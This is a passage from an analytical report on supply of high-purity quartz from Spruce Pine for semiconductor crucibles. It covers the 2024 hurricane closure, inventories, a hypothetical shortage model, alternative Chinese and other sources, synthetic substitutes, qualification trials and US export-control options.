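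Nobody published the size of the stocks. GlobalWafers called its suppliers' inventory "sufficient", and The Quartz Corp called its feedstock levels "strong". The only figure came from an investment analyst in Imerys' *Q4 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), who reasoned that if solar demand was not going to recover in 2025, Chinese companies must be holding about 18 months of stock, which he thought unrealistic. Alessandro Dazza, Imerys' chief executive, agreed that it seemed a lot but said he had "no idea" of the true amount.

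### Prices and the solar slump

The top of Goodin's price range for high-purity quartz fell from $20,000 a tonne in 2023 to $17,000 in 2024 and $12,000 in 2025, while the bottom stayed at $500. A lasting shortage should have raised prices, so these figures suggest that no severe shortage continued into 2025. They are annual estimates across every grade, however, and would probably not show a price jump that lasted a few weeks in October 2024.

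Demand was already falling when Hurricane Helene forced the closure, so the closure cannot be assumed to have been harmless. Sibelco (2025) dates the "strong downturn" in the solar market to mid-2024, before the storm. The Quartz Corp had made exceptional sales in the first half of that year, according to Imerys, and its solar customers then cut their orders while they used up their stock. K-T Feldspar's daily water use from July to September was only about a quarter of its level earlier in the year, which fits this account. Maintenance or weak demand for feldspar could also have caused the drop, but hurricane damage cannot explain it.

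The closure removed quartz that many customers did not need at the time. In Imerys' *Q3 2024 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), an analyst asked whether The Quartz Corp had used the storm to raise its prices. Dazza refused to discuss prices but called the market "relatively soft" and said customers had high inventories because their own activity was low. A closure in 2023, when both demand and the top price were higher, could have caused much more trouble.

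Semiconductor demand for quartz held up through 2024, so conditions in the chip market did less to soften the shutdown's effect on chip makers. The solar slump probably still helped them, because it left the quartz companies with spare capacity and fewer urgent orders.

### If the mines had stayed closed

Semiconductor Digest identifies crucibles as the real constraint, although some Spruce Pine quartz can go into polysilicon. A crucible shortage would take time to reach chip factories. Going from quartz sand to wafers takes several months, according to heise online's *Hurricane Helene disrupts chip supply chain*.

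That processing time delays a shortage without making it shorter. If sand takes 12 weeks to affect wafer output, wafers keep arriving for 12 weeks after the last sand leaves storage. But when the mines reopen, the first new sand also takes 12 weeks to have an effect. Only stocks shorten the gap:

weeks without new wafers = weeks of closure − weeks of stock

This hypothetical example uses invented figures because the real ones are secret. The mines close for 52 weeks and no quartz comes from anywhere else. Quartz refiners hold 6 weeks of sand, crucible makers hold another 10, and wafer makers have 6 weeks of finished crucibles. These stocks cover 22 weeks of normal use. Processing takes another 12 weeks, so wafer production stops in week 34 and resumes in week 64, a gap of 30 weeks. If chip factories have 6 weeks of wafers in stock, they go without for 24 weeks.

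The sand in storage would last 16 weeks if everyone kept using it at the normal rate, but chip makers might outbid solar manufacturers for what is left. If crucibles for chips normally take one-fifth of the sand and the chip industry could obtain all of the stored supply, it would last the industry 80 weeks.

| Share of stored sand that goes to chip crucibles (hypothetical) | Weeks of sand for chip crucibles | Weeks without new wafers | Weeks in which chip factories have none |
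|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth, as normal | 16 | 30 | 24 |
| Half | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 80 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, chip makers face a shortage of almost six months or none at all, depending on who gets the sand. They could afford to pay more for it. If a large crucible takes 50 kg of sand, the sand costs $600 at Goodin's top price for 2025. An ingot body 2.3 m long yields roughly 1,500 wafers after losses, so the sand adds about 40 cents to the cost of each. Even a tenfold price rise would add less than $4, which is small compared with the price of a 300 mm wafer. Solar manufacturers get about ten times as much silicon from each crucible, which reduces the effect of a price rise, but they sell their wafers for far less and would probably cut back first.

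Paying more would not guarantee chip makers enough quartz. Some of the sand bought for solar crucibles may not meet the stricter limits for chips, and chip makers would have little use for solar crucibles that were already fused. Long-term contracts could also tie up part of the supply. Buyers who feared a shortage might hoard quartz, so some wafer makers could run short well before the industry's combined stocks ran out.

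## Alternative sources, substitutes and export controls

The length of a real shortage would also depend on what could replace Spruce Pine's quartz, such as sand from other deposits, silica made in factories, or methods of growing silicon that use less quartz. Chips would need only a small amount of replacement sand. If wafer makers melt about 30,000 tonnes of silicon a year for chips, and each crucible holds 450 kg of silicon and takes 50 kg of sand to make, they need about 3,300 tonnes of sand a year. Smaller crystals would raise this rough estimate, but American producers sold or used around 100,000 tonnes in 2025. Rivals will find it harder to match Spruce Pine's purity and consistency than its tonnage.

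### Deposits outside China

Russia appears to be the only country besides the United States that sells natural sand for chip crucibles. In *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026), Anton Shilov names Russian Quartz LLC as the only alternative to the two Spruce Pine companies. He describes its possible output as "modest" and gives no tonnage or price.

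Norway has both ore and a refinery. *Geochemistry of quartz in the Tysfjord granitic pegmatites, northern Norway* (Zhou and Müller, 2021) describes pegmatites known for quartz with less than 50 ppm of impurities. The Quartz Corp refines quartz at Drag, in the same district. In *锚定半导体材料、光纤材料快车道*, the Chinese brokerage analysts Li and Chen (2026) put the company's Norwegian output at more than 30,000 tonnes a year. That would be ample for chips, but the figure may include Spruce Pine quartz refined at the plant. It is unclear how much sand Norwegian ore alone could supply, or whether that sand would suit chip crucibles.

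The other HPQ producers that Goodin lists outside China are Australia, Brazil, Canada and India, but Shilov does not list any of them as suppliers for chip crucibles. Brazil and Madagascar mine most of the world's lascas, a lower grade of quartz that manufacturers melt into glass or use to grow synthetic crystals. The large reserves of lascas do not make it suitable for chip crucibles.

### Chinese discoveries

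On April 10, 2025, China's Ministry of Natural Resources announced more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz reserves in Henan and Xinjiang. Goodin reports a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 percent in initial tests, or 50 to 20 ppm of impurities. According to Li and Chen, pilot plants achieved 99.995 percent, and only some samples reached 99.998 percent.

Chinese geologists had found the Henan quartz by December 2020 and the Xinjiang quartz by October 2021, before China announced the discoveries. Bloomberg Law's *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine* (2025) linked the timing of the announcement to the trade war, in which Beijing wanted to reduce American leverage.

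At the American rate of production, 35 million tonnes would last 350 years. This figure is of little use for estimating chip supply, because only part of a deposit may yield crucible sand. It also depends on whether the total refers to rock or to recoverable quartz, amounts that differ by at least a factor of four at Spruce Pine.

The Tibetan granite that Sun and colleagues studied is at an earlier stage. Their April 2026 paper covers two samples from one outcrop. After treatment with acid and chlorine, the samples contained about 30 and 40 ppm of impurities. Bela (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the quartz exceeded the threshold for high-tech manufacturing. Both samples exceed the 99.995 percent purity in China's official definition of HPQ, though pv magazine reports that the definition also limits particular impurities, inclusions and grain size. But they contain two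 to three times the 15 ppm of impurities that Haus and colleagues allow for semiconductor crucibles. The less pure sample still contained 6.6 ppm of lithium, compared with the 0.9 ppm that Sun and colleagues give for Sibelco's IOTA Standard.

Altay, in northern Xinjiang, is closer to production. An August 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*), *2026高纯石英产业链发展大会在新疆阿勒泰举办*, reports that crystal-pulling trials with quartz crucibles succeeded there, while production lines for the sand were still going through validation. The article, about an industry conference in Altay, gives no crystal sizes, failure rates or customers. It also does not specify whether the crystals were for chips or for solar cells, which tolerate more impurities.

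The same article reports that Altay's best quartz is 99.998 percent pure after physical processing alone. If that figure is right, the ore is exceptional, because the Tibetan quartz still contained about 180 to 210 ppm of impurities before acid treatment. Chinese geologists are also looking elsewhere. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) assessed two mining areas in Inner Mongolia in *Analyzing trace element distribution and purification of vein quartz*.

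### What Jiangsu Pacific Quartz sells

Jiangsu Pacific Quartz, China's largest HPQ producer, already supplies the chip industry, but mainly with glass used after the wafer has been made. Customers including the chip-equipment makers Lam Research and Tokyo Electron buy its fused-quartz tubes, rods, plates and blocks for parts such as furnace tubes and the "boats" that hold wafers during heating.

For years the company could sell these products without having its own sand approved. In November 2024, Gelonghui Finance's *Jiangsu Pacific Quartz (603688.SH)* (2024) reported the company's statement that it was selling the glass products while its semiconductor sand was still being certified. Li and Chen report that by 2025 several international equipment makers had approved the sand, and a leading Chinese memory-chip maker had tested furnace tubes made from it through its whole process for 300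 mm wafers.

Li and Chen compare the company's two semiconductor sands, PQE-1 and PQE-1A, with Sibelco's IOTA grades. Their figures for IOTA Standard differ somewhat from those of Sun and colleagues, most of all for lithium.

| Element (ppm) | PQE-1 | PQE-1A | IOTA Standard | IOTA-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 10.3 | 7.35 | 14 | 8 |
| Titanium | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Lithium | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.5 | under 0.05 |
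| Sodium | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1 | under 0.05 |
| Potassium | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.7 | under 0.05 |
| Calcium | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total, including smaller traces | 13 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

On these figures, PQE-1A matches Sibelco's purest grade in total impurities but has more of the alkali metals that soften a crucible, though still very little. The Chinese figures come from the company's own website, and Li and Chen were recommending its shares. The company advertises the sand for both crucibles and tubes, but Li and Chen's list of approvals, which they call incomplete, includes no crucible or wafer maker.

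Jiangsu Pacific can make 100,000 tonnes of HPQ sand a year and switch its lines between chip, solar and optical-fibre grades. Li and Chen do not estimate how much of this sand could meet the PQE-1A standard, and they warn that suitable ore is scarce.

Another Chinese company, Grandit, plans a plant that would make 2,220 tonnes of semiconductor quartz materials a year using methods from Heraeus Conamic UK, a British supplier, according to Yicai Global's *China's Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan* (2026). The first phase would cost about $50 million and make 720 tonnes. Its schedule allows 28 months, so it may not open until 2029. The announcement does not identify the source of the raw material, so the plant could increase China's glass output and still depend on imported sand.

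### Why purity alone is not enough

Laboratories usually calculate a purity percentage by adding up the impurities they measured and subtracting the total from 100, so any impurity they did not measure counts as silica. For the treated Tibetan sand, Sun and colleagues added up 14 elements, but not phosphorus. Their laser readings of the untreated grains averaged 50 ppm of phosphorus in one sample and 32 ppm in the other. Such readings can be too high, because silicon combined with hydrogen gives almost the same signal as phosphorus. A wafer maker would still want to know how much remained after treatment, because phosphorus changes silicon's electrical resistance.

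The calculation can also miss trapped fluid. Sun and colleagues warn that inclusions in quartz can produce bubbles in glass made from it. Most of their treated grains looked clear under a microscope, but they did not melt the sand into glass. Crucible makers also need consistent quality from one delivery to the next, which a few laboratory samples cannot establish.

For these reasons, buyers run their own trials before they accept a material, a process called qualification. A crucible maker melts the new sand and checks the glass for bubbles and sagging. A wafer maker then pulls crystals from the crucibles and tests the wafers, and its customers may want to run some of them through a chip factory, which takes months. If the supplier changes its ore or its process, buyers may have to repeat some of this work.

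Rare faults make the trials long. Suppose a new sand ruins one crystal in 20. It would still pass ten trials without a failure about 60 percent of the time:

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

A wafer maker needs 59 successful runs in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 20. At three days a run, this would take one furnace about six months. Ten furnaces would take under three weeks, but the maker might not be able to sell the crystals they produce.

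Jiangsu Pacific's record shows how long the process can take. The company began seeking international approval for its semiconductor glass in 2015 or 2016 and received its first, from Tokyo Electron, at the end of 2019. It started work on its own sand in 2022, received the first approvals from equipment makers in 2024 and passed the memory-chip maker's tests in 2025. These approvals were for furnace parts, and crucible sand probably takes at least as long because the crucible has to hold molten silicon for days.

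Buyers also have little reason to rush trials of new suppliers in normal times. Sand is such a small part of a wafer's cost that a cheaper supplier saves almost nothing, while a bad batch can ruin a whole crystal. A shortage would give wafer makers a reason to hurry, and they could run trials in parallel and accept more failed crystals.

### Synthetic silica and cultured quartz

Synthetic silica, which is purer than any natural sand, already lines some crucibles. In the design Kemmochi and Coolich describe, it makes up 3 to 25 percent of the wall's thickness. Makers could use it for the whole wall, but an all-synthetic crucible might sag sooner because synthetic silica can contain more water and lacks the aluminium that stiffens natural quartz glass.

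Raw material is unlikely to limit production, because polysilicon plants already produce far more silicon tetrachloride as a by-product than crucibles would require. Manufacturers would need more equipment to turn it into dense, dry grains of silica. In May 2026, Jiangsu Pacific started building a plant to make 450 tonnes of synthetic quartz materials a year, and its 99.9999 percent pure synthetic sand is in pilot production. 450 tonnes of sand would make about 9,000 whole crucibles, or 90,000 linings at 5 kg each, which is more than the 67,000 or so chip crucibles implied by the estimate above. The cost of synthetic crucible sand is uncertain because public prices are hard to find.

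Growers make cultured quartz by dissolving natural quartz in hot alkaline water under pressure and letting it crystallise on seeds. It is used mostly for parts that keep time in electronic circuits. Goodin gives a price of $200 a kilogram for the crystals as grown, or $200,000 a tonne, which is about 17 times the price of the most expensive HPQ in 2025. Goodin cites this price as the reason manufacturers seldom use cultured quartz in place of HPQ.

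Chipmakers could afford this price in an emergency. The 50 kg needed for a large crucible would cost $10,000, or about $7 for each of the 1,500 wafers. Chip factories spend thousands of dollars processing each advanced wafer.

Volume is a bigger obstacle. The United States imported about 70 tonnes of cultured quartz in 2025 and exported 45, while making chip crucibles from it would take thousands of tonnes. China supplied 89 percent of American imports of cultured quartz from 2021 to 2024. Growers would also have to show that the alkaline water used to grow the crystals had not left too much sodium or lithium in them.

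### Using less natural quartz

Crucible makers already reserve their best sand for the inside of the wall. Xiao and Jia (2025), in *光伏石英砂龙头，半导体国产替代加快*, report that solar crucible sand in China cost 60,500 yuan a tonne (about $8,500) for the inner layer, 27,500 yuan (about $3,900) for the middle and 19,000 yuan (about $2,700) for the outside in October 2025. A thinner inner layer would use less of the scarcest sand, but the wall dissolves during the run, so the layer has to be thick enough to last.

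Using each crucible longer would save more quartz. Pulling two ingots from each chip crucible instead of one would halve the quartz needed per ingot. Solar manufacturers already pull about eight, but their quality limits are looser. The second ingot would grow from a melt containing metals left behind by the first, and the crucible wall would have more time to deteriorate. Chip makers might relax their limits for less demanding products, but probably not for their most advanced chips.

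Float-zone growth needs no crucible. A coil melts a narrow band of an upright silicon rod. Surface tension holds the liquid in place, helped by the coil's magnetic field. As the band moves along the rod, the silicon behind it freezes into a single crystal. Manufacturers sell float-zone wafers for high-voltage electronics and radiation detectors, where their low oxygen content is an advantage.

Commercial float-zone crystals reach about 200 mm in diameter, but AI processors and their memory use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. Wider crystals are harder to grow because the molten band is heavier and harder to heat evenly, and the coil needs more power, which can cause electrical arcs. Even if growers solved the size problem, chip makers would have to adapt to wafers without the oxygen precipitates that trap stray metals. The float-zone method also needs smooth, crack-free polysilicon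 rods, which cost more than the broken polysilicon used to fill a crucible.

### Restricting exports to China

The US government has little idea how much Spruce Pine quartz goes to China. American trade statistics put HPQ in the same categories as other quartz and high-silica sand, so Goodin cannot estimate exports reliably. *Silicon Security*, Bring's 2026 memo for the Bull Moose Project, an American policy group, calls for separate trade codes for HPQ before the government tries to use quartz as leverage. The request would go to the 484(f) Committee, where trade and customs officials set the statistical categories. Bring also wants the US Geological Survey to name HPQ as a critical material.

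Trade codes would show where the sand goes first, but a crucible maker in one country can sell to a wafer maker in another. Tracing the quartz to its final user would also require information from the two mining companies, both of which are foreign-owned.

The US government can restrict quartz exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods as well as technology. In August 2026 it restricted exports of tungsten waste and recycled battery material (Hsiao, 2026, *US locks down tungsten and battery scrap exports*), which shows that it is willing to use such measures for minerals.

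The US Commerce Department does not appear to have introduced an export control specifically for high-purity quartz. Its chip rules, first issued in 2022, require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that an exporter knows will help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. The rules could cover quartz shipped directly to such a factory, but probably not sand sold to a crucible maker several steps earlier in the supply chain. So far, federal policy on quartz has tended to support production, including through the research money proposed for Sibelco.

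The American Ceramic Society describes Spruce Pine as leverage against China's dominance in rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and predicts that advanced chip production worldwide would stop within months if shipments ended. It cites no evidence for that timetable, which doesn't account for stocks or the option of diverting sand from solar to chip production. If the US banned exports only to China, other countries could still make crucibles and wafers from American quartz and sell them to China, unless Washington restricted those too.

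The consultancy BRG takes a more cautious view in *When the Chips Are Down*. It regards HPQ as a real dependency because buyers cannot quickly qualify a replacement, but considers China's position in rare earths much stronger. It also warns that each restriction shows the target country what to stockpile and replace.

China is already trying to replace American quartz, so an export ban would mainly affect how quickly it does so. Cheap imports and weak solar demand are holding back Chinese producers. Jiangsu Pacific's revenue fell from 7.2 billion yuan in 2023 to 1.0 billion in 2025. A ban would raise prices in China and give wafer makers a reason to test domestic sand that they can now ignore. It would restrict them only until they had qualified enough domestic sand, and stocks could cover part of that time.

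China could also retaliate by restricting its own quartz exports. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* reports that China has slowed shipments of quartz and germanium to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips.
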